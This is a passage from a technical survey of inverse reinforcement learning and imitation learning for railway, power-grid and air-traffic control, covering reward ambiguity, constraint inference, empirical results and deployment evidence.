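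The 2024 position paper by Mussi and colleagues describes three forms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Maximum-margin IRL picks the reward under which the expert's actions outscore all others by the largest margin, and it needs demonstrations without mistakes. Bayesian IRL combines the demonstrations with prior beliefs about likely rewards, which makes it handle mistakes better but takes more computation. Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

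### A dispatcher who always holds the freight train

Suppose a late intercity train with 400 passengers is catching up with a freight train. If the dispatcher holds the freight train in a siding, the freight train loses 8 minutes and the intercity loses none. If the freight train goes first, the intercity loses 5 minutes, or 2,000 passenger-minutes. The dispatcher held the freight train in all 20 such cases on record.

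One day the siding is closed. The freight train can wait only on a track that a commuter train with 600 passengers needs, and waiting there would delay the commuter train by 4 minutes. The intercity has 100 passengers. The table shows the value of each choice under three rewards.

| Reward | Recorded cases: hold | Recorded cases: freight first | New case: hold | New case: freight first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
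| −1 per passenger-minute of delay | 0 | −2,000 | −2,400 | −500 |
| −1 if a freight train goes ahead of an intercity | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the recorded cases, no choice is better than holding the freight train under any of the three rewards. In the new case, an agent that minimises passenger delay sends the freight train first, while an agent with the fixed priority rule holds it. An agent with a reward of zero has no reason to prefer either.

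Maximum-entropy IRL can rule out the zero reward, since it predicts that the dispatcher would hold the freight train half the time. Twenty holds in a row would then have a probability of about one in a million. It can't separate the other two. If each passenger-minute costs *a* and each breach of priority costs *b*, the probability of holding the freight train in a recorded case is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2000a+b)}}$$

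Only the sum 2,000*a* + *b* affects the fit. With *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 0, the sum is 6 and the model holds the freight train 99.8% of the time. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 6, the sum is also 6, so the fit is identical. In the new case, the agent should hold the freight train only if *b* is greater than 1,900*a*, which is true for the second pair of values but not the first.

The unit chosen for delay, an arbitrary detail, may then decide whether 600 commuters wait. Because the dispatcher never deviates, larger weights always fit better, so designers usually add a penalty on large weights. If this penalty is the sum of the squared weights and the program counts single passenger-minutes, nearly all the credit goes to passenger delay, because 2,000 is much larger than 1. If the designer first divides the delay by 100,000, so that a whole day's delay lies between 0 and 1, nearly all the credit goes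 to the priority rule.

Another thousand recordings of the same situation wouldn't help. A recording of the new case would, and so would asking the dispatcher about it.

### Ambiguity that remains with a complete record

Even a record of the dispatcher's choice in every possible situation would fit many rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed an expert who always acts optimally. In the simplest case, the number of states is finite, the transition probabilities are known and the reward depends only on the state. The expert's action $a_1$ must then lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives:

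$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1)\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s') \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from state *s*′ if the expert continues as before. A reward of zero always satisfies the condition, because it makes both sides zero. If a reward satisfies the condition, so does twice that reward. Potential-based shaping produces still more rewards that satisfy it, because shaping never changes which policy is best. This makes shaping safe for training, but it also means that nobody can tell a shaped reward from the original by watching an optimal expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

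Behaviour also can't show how an expert values the separate outcomes of one action. Suppose a switching operation works 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and −9 for failure averages 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so an operator would behave the same under it as under a reward of 0 for both outcomes. If new equipment then cuts the failure rate to 1%, the first reward averages 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 while the second still averages 0, so an agent trained on the first might now switch whenever it can.

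Skalse and Abate proved in a 2022 paper that a reward inferred using any of the three standard models of an expert is not guaranteed to produce the right best policy once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. A new power line or faster trains would change the transition probabilities, so the inferred reward may fail on a changed network. This weakens the main argument for preferring inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to imitation. The guarantee still holds when only the starting situation changes, so a different timetable may be harmless if the state includes it. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions and unlimited data. A designer with good reasons to consider only a few rewards may still get the right one.

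### Wrong models of the expert

To infer a reward, an algorithm needs a model of how experts choose. In the same paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in that model are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true reward.

| Assumed expert | How the expert chooses | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes a best action | None |
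| Boltzmann-rational | Takes action *a* with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where *Q* is the best return possible after *a* | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Balances a high return against varied choices | At least a wrong weight on variety |

A Boltzmann model suits a dispatcher who makes mistakes of all kinds but picks the best plan more often than any other. It fails for a dispatcher who regularly avoids the best plan because arranging it takes six phone calls. The algorithm would infer that the plan itself is bad, and the agent would avoid it too, even though the agent may not have to phone anyone.

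A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how large the resulting errors can be. On its scale from 0 to 1, two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. The paper proves that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no algorithm based on a standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

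Reward shaping explains why assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a dispatcher discounts the future by 0.98 per step, but the algorithm assumes 0.99. The algorithm can add 0.99Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to any reward without changing how well that reward fits the dispatcher's behavior. Under the dispatcher's own discount factor, this addition equals the harmless shaping term 0.98Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) plus an extra 0.01Φ(*s*′). If the potential Φ reaches 1,000 while ordinary rewards stay below 1, the extra term reaches 10 per step and outweighs the ordinary rewards.

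These are worst cases. An algorithm that can only adjust weights on delay and missed connections cannot add such a potential. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those allowed. A short list of features therefore protects against absurd rewards, but it can exclude the right one. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously and examining the learned rewards.

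### Experts of different skill

A control room has experienced and less experienced staff, and the differences between them carry information. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start from a known formula for every reward that makes one expert optimal:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a)$$

*V* can be almost any function of the state and amounts to reward shaping. ζ(*s*, *a*) is the loss from taking action *a* instead of the expert's action. It is zero for the expert's own actions and can be any positive number for the others, up to a ceiling that depends on the discount factor. One expert's behaviour shows that the other actions are no better, but not how much worse they are.

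If a less skilled expert takes those other actions, a known limit on that expert's loss also limits how bad the actions can be. Suppose a junior dispatcher sometimes sends the freight train first, and the railway knows that this dispatcher's total loss is at most 3 units. If the dispatcher meets the situation twice per episode, after discounting, and sends the freight train first half the time, each use of that action can lose at most 3 / (2 × 0.5) = 3 units. Additional experts who act exactly like the best expert don't narrow the set of possible rewards. Poiani and colleagues found that additional experts narrow it most when they act differently from the best expert and still perform almost as well.

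The result requires an optimal expert, finite numbers of states and actions, and a known limit on the loss of every other expert. It also takes more data, especially if the less skilled experts rarely choose some of their actions. Because the limits only cap the losses, they never rule out a reward of zero.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for an optimal expert. They keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator's loss stays within a limit stated for that person, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. A reward that is the same everywhere stays in the set unless the designer adds further conditions. They proved that the set approaches the right one if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the stated limits are small. It can do so even if nobody is close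 to optimal, provided every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. They also constructed cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and ranking methods keep a fixed error however small their own error bound becomes. Their experiments used grid worlds and language models.

Both methods need limits on people's losses, measured by the still unknown reward. A railway could estimate that a junior dispatcher causes 5% more delay than a senior one. But if only the senior dispatcher protects connections, the real difference is larger than 5%. The stated limit would then be too low, and the methods could exclude the true reward.

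### Too many states to learn from

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, a study partly funded by AI4REALNET, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) examined whether an algorithm can learn the whole set of possible rewards on a large problem. They assumed an optimal expert and a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities and the reward are linear combinations of known features. This structure makes many other learning problems manageable, but they proved that the number of expert samples must still grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the algorithm can ask what the expert would do in any state. No company could collect that many samples for a large power grid.

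Their solution is to check one candidate reward at a time. The program calculates how much return the expert would lose compared with the best policy for that reward:

$$\bar{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{E}(r)$$

The score of a reward *r* is $J^*(r) - J^E(r)$, the highest expected return under *r* minus the expert's expected return. A score of 0 means that the reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, and a small score means that it almost does. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who always eats a muffin because they like it slightly more than cake and hate soup. A reward that puts the cake ahead of the muffin by 0.01 scores 0.01, and one that favours the soup and penalises both the muffin and the cake scores 2. The strict definition rejects both rewards because neither scores 0.

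The score still doesn't reflect mistakes about options the expert never chose. A reward that rates the soup at 1, the muffin at 0.99 and the cake at −1 also scores 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues state that the true reward can't be identified without further information, such as the expert's preferences between alternatives.

For a linear MDP, the number of samples their algorithm needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The bound is still very large because the number of practice episodes grows with the fifth power of the horizon. For a day of 288 steps, that factor alone is about 2 trillion. This is a worst-case bound, and practical problems may need far fewer episodes, but the team did not test the algorithm in experiments. They also consider linear MDPs too restrictive for many real applications.

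The idea of scoring candidates may be more useful to operators than the algorithm. A railway could calculate how well its dispatchers do under the penalties in Flatland's 2026 reward and look into the days with the largest losses. On those days, either the dispatchers made mistakes or the reward omits something they care about.

### Inferring limits

Operators' behaviour also reflects rules. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and infers the limits, so its result is a constrained MDP. In the method of Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the designer supplies a simple reward, such as a short flight time, and a model of the task without the unknown limits. The program then works as follows:

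1. It calculates how probable each trajectory would be without further limits, using the maximum-entropy formula.
2. It lists possible limits, each of which forbids one state, action or feature, and discards any that a demonstration breaks.
3. For each remaining limit, it adds up the probability of the trajectories that the limit would exclude, and adopts the limit with the highest total.
4. It repeats the process until another limit would barely improve the fit.

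Suppose aircraft can fly straight through a zone or pass it to the north or south. The model, using only flight time, assigns a probability of 70% to the straight route, 20% to the northern route and 10% to the southern route. In 20 recorded flights, controllers sent 13 north, 7 south and none straight through. Closing the zone in the model raises the probability of the northern route to 67% and of the southern route to 33%. This makes each recorded flight 3.3 times as probable, so the program infers that the zone is closed.

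Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It recovered the limits that shaped the behaviour but missed one that hardly any trajectory would have broken anyway. It also detected an obstacle from recordings of 16 volunteers walking around it, but inferred three limits that didn't exist. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to tasks in which chance affects the outcome and experts tolerate some risk.

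*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of possible limits with a neural network that estimates whether an action is allowed in a given state. Training alternates between teaching an agent to maximise the known reward within the current limits and comparing its behaviour with the expert's. The network becomes stricter about things the agent does but the expert never does, while an added term in the training objective favours forbidding as little as possible. This version handles continuous states and doesn't need the transition probabilities. In experiments, the learned limits also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards.

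The program's inference depends on the reward that the designer supplies. Suppose the reward counts delay equally for all trains. In the recorded freight cases, sending the freight train first adds 5 minutes of delay and holding it adds 8. The dispatcher always holds it, so the program infers that a freight train may not go ahead of an intercity. The dispatcher may have been acting out of concern for passengers, but the agent will follow the inferred prohibition even when doing so keeps 600 commuters waiting.

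Scobee and Sastry's method requires demonstrations with no violations. European grid rules allow some short overloads as exceptions. If the designer leaves these exceptions out of the features, one permitted overload in the record stops the program from inferring a limit.

### When equipment prevents the violation

Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited". In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 km/h, while the engine limits its acceleration. The difference between these two kinds of constraint matters for learning what an operator considers safe, but not for predicting what the car will do.

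Interlocking prevents a dispatcher from setting conflicting routes, so none appear in the record, whether the dispatcher avoided them or requested them and relied on the interlocking to block them. An agent trained on this record could learn either that conflicting routes are forbidden or that no one needs to avoid them. The same ambiguity would arise in the Flatland railway simulator if the record contained only the trains' positions, because Flatland blocks moves into occupied cells.

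Protective relays cause a different error because they act only after an overload has begun. The record therefore contains overloads, so the program can't infer a ban on them. It may instead infer a ban on long overloads, even though the relays cut them short and the operator did nothing. An agent might then leave overloads for the relays to clear, which can start a cascade.

A company can reduce these errors by recording operators' requests, including those the equipment rejected, as well as the results, and by marking every event that a relay ended. It does not need to infer written limits, such as thermal ratings and separation distances, because a designer can put them straight into a constraint or a shield. Inference is more useful for unwritten rules, such as avoiding a substation whose switches often stick. But operators are likely to break such a rule when they have to, and a method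 that can only infer limits that are never broken will then miss it.

### The claim that IRL makes agents more reliable

In their position paper, Mussi and colleagues argue that IRL makes agents more reliable and robust because misleading rewards cause failures, good rewards are hard to write, and experts' behaviour contains the missing information, which IRL can extract.

Misleading rewards have caused failures, such as the trains that never departed. But training on a reward inferred from dispatchers would not have made Flatland's deadlocked trains coordinate.

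Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) removes only part of the difficulty of writing a good reward. The designer no longer sets the weights but, in most versions, still chooses the features. If passengers' missed connections aren't among them, IRL will attribute the dispatcher's efforts to prevent missed connections to other features.

Experts' behaviour contains the missing information mainly for routine work. Records contain few emergencies, and they don't show what operators would do without protective equipment. They also reflect human limits. Grid operators look for remedies largely by hand, so they may avoid a complicated topology because checking it takes too long. An algorithm that assumes operators' choices are near-optimal would conclude that complicated topologies are bad, and the agent would lose one of its advantages over people.

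The argument is weakest on whether IRL can extract the right reward. The position paper lists computation, high-dimensional states, data collection and the availability of experts as limits. It omits ambiguity about which reward explains the expert's behaviour, although Metelli and Restelli, who co-wrote it, had worked on that problem with Poiani earlier the same year. In familiar situations, this ambiguity does little harm, and matching the expert's features can produce behaviour as good as the expert's. Imitation may achieve the same with less effort. But robustness means behaving well in unfamiliar situations, where the theory gives no guarantee.

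Mussi and colleagues also suggest that operators may accept an agent more readily if it acts as they would. This is plausible but applies equally to imitation. IRL has the advantage that operators can read and dispute a statement such as "one route change is worth five minutes of delay", which they can't do with the millions of parameters in a policy network. The advantage disappears if the reward is itself a large neural network.

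The position paper acknowledges serious limits. Most IRL methods must find a new policy, or at least improve the current one, each time they change the reward. Anwar and colleagues call this step very time-consuming and reuse older simulations to avoid some of it. RL2Grid allowed up to 48 hours to train one agent, so fully retraining after each of 50 reward changes could take 100 days. High-dimensional states make it impossible to learn the whole set of rewards, so a designer can work only with a few candidate rewards or a short list of features.

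Mussi and colleagues note that data collection raises ethical questions. Employers could also use a detailed record of every decision to monitor staff. The record must include what the operator knew at the time, such as the forecast on the screen and a phone call about a faulty switch. Without the call, the operator's choice looks like a mistake or a strange preference.

IRL from old records takes almost no operator time, which is less than ratings or comparisons seem to need, but old records also leave the most ambiguity about the reward. Experts still need to be available because the records contain the situations that happened to occur rather than those that would distinguish one reward from another. To choose between passenger delay and the priority rule, for example, someone has to ask the dispatcher about the day the siding was closed.

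## Results of learning from demonstrations on grids, railways and air traffic

In studies of learning from demonstrations, the "expert" is sometimes a human operator and sometimes a computer program. Engineers wrote the program's objective, so copying the program may produce a faster controller but can't show reward designers what operators want.

### Power grids: copying a program

Two imitation studies on Grid2Op, both partly funded by AI4REALNET, train models to copy rule-based experts without inferring a reward. The earlier one, *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024), uses a 14-substation grid and two experts. Both experts act only when a line exceeds 97% of its limit. The greedy expert simulates every topology action and picks the one that leaves the lowest load on the busiest line. The N-1 expert repeats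 these simulations with different lines out of service and picks the action that gives the lowest load after the worst outage. It skips several lines whose loss the greedy expert could rarely handle.

A neural network was trained to reproduce about 196,000 of the experts' decisions, all from days on which the expert succeeded. On new decisions, it chose the expert's action 76% of the time. The experts' simulations used forecasts of demand and generation that the network didn't receive, so the experts could choose different actions in two nearly identical grid states. The researchers suspect that this missing information caused some of the network's errors.

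The study measures safety by the share of days on which the grid kept supplying its customers. In the test with random outages, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for four hours twice a day.

| Controller | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert (greedy during outages) | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |
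| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.6 ms |
| Network, with a simulation to reject bad actions | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11 ms |
| As above, with the greedy expert taking over during overloads | 99.85% | 93.76% | 33 ms |
| As above, with the N-1 expert taking over instead | 99.97% | 95.17% | 93 ms |

During random outages, the network alone did better than the greedy expert but worse than the N-1 expert, and it had learned from both. The combinations of network and expert did better than either expert alone. De Jong and colleagues say this may be because the network favours common actions, which work in many situations, over rare and specialised ones. They didn't compare their agents with reinforcement learning.

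Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, made that comparison on a grid with 118 substations and 2,030 available topology actions. Their expert is again a greedy program, which acts when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. Ordinary imitation learning uses only the action the expert took, a "hard label". Because the greedy program simulates every action anyway, the team could use all the results to build a "soft label", which divides the credit among several good actions. If action *a* leaves the busiest line at a share $\rho_a$ of its limit, its credit is

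$$\Psi(a) = \frac{e^{(1-\rho_a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{(1-\rho_{a'})/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

Suppose three actions leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95%. A hard label gives all the credit to the action that reaches 85%. The soft label gives it 73%, gives 27% to the action that reaches 86%, and gives almost nothing to the last. The network therefore learns that the first two actions are nearly equally good.

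In operation, the network ranks the actions and a program simulates them in that order until one brings the load on every line below 90%. If none does, the agent does nothing. A variant takes the ten highest-ranked actions and picks the one with the lowest N-1 load. The test covered 52 simulated weeks with 20 random seeds. A controller that never acts scores 0, completing every week scores 80, and keeping costs and energy losses low adds up to 20 more points.

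| Controller | Average score | Median survival, of 2,016 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.9 | 1,014 |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 1,026 |
| Reinforcement learning with a search for robust topologies | 41.8 | 1,263 |
| Imitation, hard labels | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Imitation, soft labels | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| Imitation, soft labels and N-1 check | 44.4 | 1,299 |

With hard labels, the network only matched its expert, but with soft labels it scored 16% higher. The N-1 check raised that margin to 17%.

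The soft-label agent's advantage over reinforcement learning is less certain. Without the N-1 check, it scores 2 points higher than the better reinforcement-learning agent, just under twice the standard error if the reported spread is between seeds. Hassouna and colleagues found that Grid2Op rejected many valid actions near disconnected lines. Fixing this raised the simpler reinforcement-learning agent's score by 2.3 points, about as much as the soft-label agent's lead. (The table shows both agents after the fix.) Both reinforcement-learning agents had also started by imitating a greedy program, so the results don't compare imitation with reinforcement learning alone.

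The best agent kept the grid running for a median of only four and a half days out of seven. The study reports scores and survival times but not how often lines were overloaded or the grid failed the N-1 test.

Soft labels would be hard to obtain from human operators, because a recording shows only the action the operator took. A grid company could simulate the alternatives afterwards, but each action's credit would then depend on line loads rather than the operator's judgement. The formula in effect contains a hand-written reward for keeping the busiest line's load low.

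### Railways: predicting delays and copying planners

In *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (AAAI 2026), Elliker, Read and colleagues use imitation learning to predict traffic on the Belgian railway, not to control trains. They trained their model on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on records from 2024, using a dataset of more than three million train operations. They call the expert that the model imitates "purely notional" because it represents patterns in past traffic rather than any decision-maker. Those patterns combine the effects of dispatchers, drivers, signals and faults.

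The model takes a snapshot of all trains and predicts whether each will advance by zero, one or two stations in the next 30 seconds. It repeats this step to simulate the next half hour. After 50 simulations, it uses the median arrival time as its prediction.

Plain copying has a known weakness here. Small errors put the simulated trains in situations that never occurred in the records, where the model makes larger errors. A standard remedy called DAgger asks the expert what to do in each new situation, but nobody can put that question to past traffic. The team's drift-correction method creates the missing answers from the records:

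1. Start from a recorded snapshot and let the current model move the trains.
2. Compare each simulated train with the real train's position at the next snapshot.
3. If the simulated train is level or ahead, the correct action is to stay. If it is one station behind, the correct action is to advance by one, and if it is further behind, by two.
4. Train the model on these corrections, giving less weight to trains that have drifted further.

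In the simplest version of the weighting formula, a train two stations behind counts one third as much as a train in the right place.

The team compared this method with plain copying and with direct prediction, in which a model estimates future delays without simulating the steps in between. The table gives the average error in seconds over 1.6 million predictions.

| Model | Direct prediction | Plain copying | Drift correction |
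|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 19 million parameters | 60.5 | 56.2 | 52.2 |
| Simpler neural network, 1.4 million parameters | 64.3 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 64.5 | 66.8 | Not tested |

With drift correction, even the simpler network beat the transformer trained for direct prediction. The best model's error rose from 22 seconds for arrivals within five minutes to 83 seconds for arrivals 25 to 30 minutes ahead.

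Elliker and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which, like adversarial IRL, trains the policy against a discriminator. Every run ended with a model that always predicted the same action. They suspect that the discriminator mixed up the behaviour of different trains, which could also happen with adversarial IRL on a busy network.

The study measures prediction errors, not safety. The model has no explicit rule against two trains occupying the same section of track and has to learn this from the records. Its 80% prediction intervals are also too narrow, containing the actual delay only about 70% of the time. The team attributes this to rare extreme delays, when a dispatcher would most need a reliable forecast.

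A developer might use such a model as a simulator for training a dispatching agent, but the model predicts what happens under the usual dispatching. If dispatchers normally hold trains before a certain junction, the model learns to predict stops there. It can't predict what would happen if a dispatcher let the trains through.

An older Flatland baseline learned from demonstrations generated by planning programs. According to Flatland's *Imitation Learning Training*, pure imitation could bring slightly more than half of the trains to their destinations on small maps. Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning gave about the same average as reinforcement learning alone, but improved the worst results. The baseline copies actions and does not infer a reward. Its completion rate is weak evidence of safety because the simulator prevents collisions.

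None of this work estimates what dispatchers value, though such an estimate could help set reward weights. *Railway Operation Rescheduling System via Dynamic Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses a weighted sum of terms for train speed, congestion and the difference between the current distribution of trains and the planned one. IRL could in principle infer these weights from dispatchers' decisions, but it would need data on their orders and the alternatives open to them, and records of train movements contain neither.

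### Air traffic: rewards from human decisions

IRL is also uncommon in aviation. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Aviation and Future Outlooks*, Nigam, Choi and colleagues found just over 100 aerospace engineering papers that mention it, compared with more than 3,000 in all of engineering. Of the 24 studies they describe in detail, most concern pilots, drones or flight paths, and many only copy actions. Two infer a reward in order to reproduce or predict air traffic management. Nigam and colleagues attribute the shortage of aviation studies partly to restricted data, a lack of standard benchmarks, and the difficulty of guaranteeing that an inferred reward leads to safe behaviour.

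Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, applied maximum-entropy IRL to three days of landings at Seattle-Tacoma airport. The records contain aircraft positions but not controllers' instructions, so the "expert" is really the controllers and pilots together. A planning program looks for the flight path τ with the lowest cost:

$$C(\tau) = \int_\tau \big(1 + J(s)\big)\,d\ell$$

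Here *ℓ* is distance along the path and *J* is the penalty the algorithm learns. One part of *J* depends on location, and the other rises when two aircraft get too close.

The location penalty starts at 100 in every small block of airspace. For each recorded landing, the algorithm lowers the penalty where the real aircraft flew and raises it where the planner's aircraft flew. After learning the routes, it learns the distances at which the spacing penalty begins. The researchers set the strength of the spacing penalty by hand.

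With the learned penalties, the planner followed the recorded routes more closely than a planner that only minimised distance. But the penalty can't show why aircraft avoided an area. One kilometre through a block that no aircraft visited adds 101 to the total the planner minimises, so it would choose a 50-kilometre detour through blocks without a penalty, whether the block was closed or aircraft just didn't need it on three January days. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that other autonomous aircraft could use the airspace that the model identifies as unused. To do that safely, someone would first have to find out which of those areas are open.

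The evidence on safety is weak. The researchers show five simultaneous landings and write that the spacing penalty eliminates the possibility of collisions, but no penalty can guarantee that. They do not report the number of separation violations, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing in a realistic air traffic simulator.

Bloem and Bambos, in *Ground Delay Program Analytics with Behavioral Cloning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, directly compare copying and IRL on human decisions. When traffic managers expect more arrivals than an airport can handle, they can start a ground delay program, which keeps flights waiting at their departure airports. The data cover 455 summer days from 2011 to 2013 at Newark and San Francisco, and for each hour they include 125 measurements of weather, schedules and other conditions. The data leave out the conference calls in which airlines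 tell traffic managers their preferences.

To copy the managers, the researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their IRL method starts with a similar forest and works backwards to a reward:

1. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the forest gives a score *q*(*s*, *a*), based on how often managers took that action in similar situations.
2. The algorithm treats this score as the total future reward. It subtracts the discounted score of the best action one hour later, which leaves the reward for the current hour: $r_t = q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma \max_{a'} q(s_{t+1},a')$.
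3. It fits these rewards with a weighted sum of eight features, such as the number of aircraft waiting in the air and the number of unused landing slots.
4. A planning program simulates the next few hours and picks the action with the highest total reward.

For example, if the forest scores the managers' action at 0.8 and the best action an hour later at 0.9, a discount factor of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44.

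The table compares the predictions using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model predicts most of the real events with few false alarms.

| Decision | Newark, copying | Newark, IRL | San Francisco, copying | San Francisco, IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program in force this hour | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Start of a program | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Early cancellation | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

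The copying model did better than the IRL model in every comparison. At Newark, the IRL model predicted 139 of the 208 program starts but raised 1,502 false alarms, while the copying model predicted 124 with 273 false alarms. At San Francisco, the IRL model predicted only 24 of 297 starts. The high scores for predicting whether a program is in force mean little, because a rule that continues the previous plan scores 0.90 at Newark and 0.87 at San Francisco without predicting any starts or cancellations.

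The inferred rewards are partly plausible. At both airports, the two largest penalties are for having at least five aircraft waiting in the air and for leaving landing slots unused while flights wait on the ground. Managers have to balance these two risks. However, the Newark reward gives a small bonus for each aircraft waiting in the air, which makes little sense. The eight features explain only 30% of the variation in the calculated rewards at Newark and 21% at San Francisco, and Bloem and Bambos advise treating the weights with suspicion.

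The researchers suggest several reasons for the poor result, including missing features and an oversimplified model of waiting aircraft. The managers may also react to current conditions without planning ahead, whereas IRL assumes they are trying to maximise a long-term reward. At Newark, the rewards fitted best with a discount factor of 0.4, so a reward three hours away keeps only 6% of its weight. At San Francisco, they fitted best with a factor of 0, which would have made IRL just a complicated form of copying, so the researchers used 0.2. Another possible cause is step 2, because the forest's score reflects how predictable a decision is, and predictable decisions aren't necessarily valuable. The study measures only how well the models predict managers' decisions, so it can't show whether following either model would be safe.

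### From copying actions to inferring rewards

Missing information and rare decisions cause problems for both IRL and imitation. At Newark, managers started a program in only about 1 in 35 of the hours when none was already planned, and both models predicted these starts poorly.

The successes of imitation are harder to carry over to IRL. The gain from soft labels came from simulating alternatives with an objective the researchers already knew, so it isn't evidence that an algorithm can discover an unknown one. Software experts could still provide a useful test of IRL. The soft-label formula has the same form as the Boltzmann model of an expert, with 1 minus the busiest line's load as the value of each action. A researcher could give an IRL algorithm only the greedy program's choices and check whether it infers the known objective, which is to keep the load on the busiest line low. If the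 algorithm fails, researchers have little reason to trust the objective it infers for a human operator.

The main argument for IRL is that a reward should still work when conditions change. The grid results offer only a limited comparison. When random outages began, the share of days completed fell by 10 percentage points for the copying network and by 8 for the N-1 expert, so copying held up almost as well as its better expert. However, the network's training had already included the loss of these lines, so a new power line or substation would be a harder test.

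IRL's poor result on ground delay programs doesn't show whether an inferred reward would predict decisions at a new airport better than a copying model, because Bloem and Bambos trained and tested each model at the same airport. Their data would allow a fairer test, in which a reward inferred at Newark is used to predict decisions at San Francisco and compared with a copying model trained only at Newark. The penalties at the two airports were similar, which suggests that the reward might transfer.

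## What must be shown before deployment

Before a network company lets a trained agent act, it has to support three claims: that the reward expresses what the network's operators and users want, that the policy stays within the safety limits, and that both remain true when the network changes. Evidence for one claim may do little to support the others. For example, a high return doesn't show that the reward is sound, because the reward may leave out missed connections. Even with a sound reward, an agent can still deadlock a railway.

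| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The reward expresses what people want | Operators and users rank new outcomes, including rare ones, and the reward ranks them the same way | A high return, or approval of the formula on paper |
| The policy stays within the limits | Long tests of the exact policy to be installed, with failures it didn't meet in training and a second simulator to check the first | A low average number of violations across several training runs |
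| Both remain true when the network changes | Tests on later data and on planned changes such as a new line, with a rule for when to withdraw the agent | Good results on unseen days from the training period |

The last row matters because an agent can do well on unseen days from the training period but much worse on later days, as El Manyari and colleagues' planning agents did.

A reward can also go out of date while the policy works as before. Suppose a railway cuts a branch line from six trains an hour to one. A missed connection now delays a passenger by an hour instead of ten minutes, but its weight in the reward stays the same until someone changes it.

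### Agents that kept aircraft apart and still failed on safety

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the project's agents took practical exams from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers hadn't seen. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor graded each skill.

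Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for flight paths with the evolutionary method CMA-ES, so neither agent uses reinforcement learning. The developers revised Hawk after the first exam and entered it again.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
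| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

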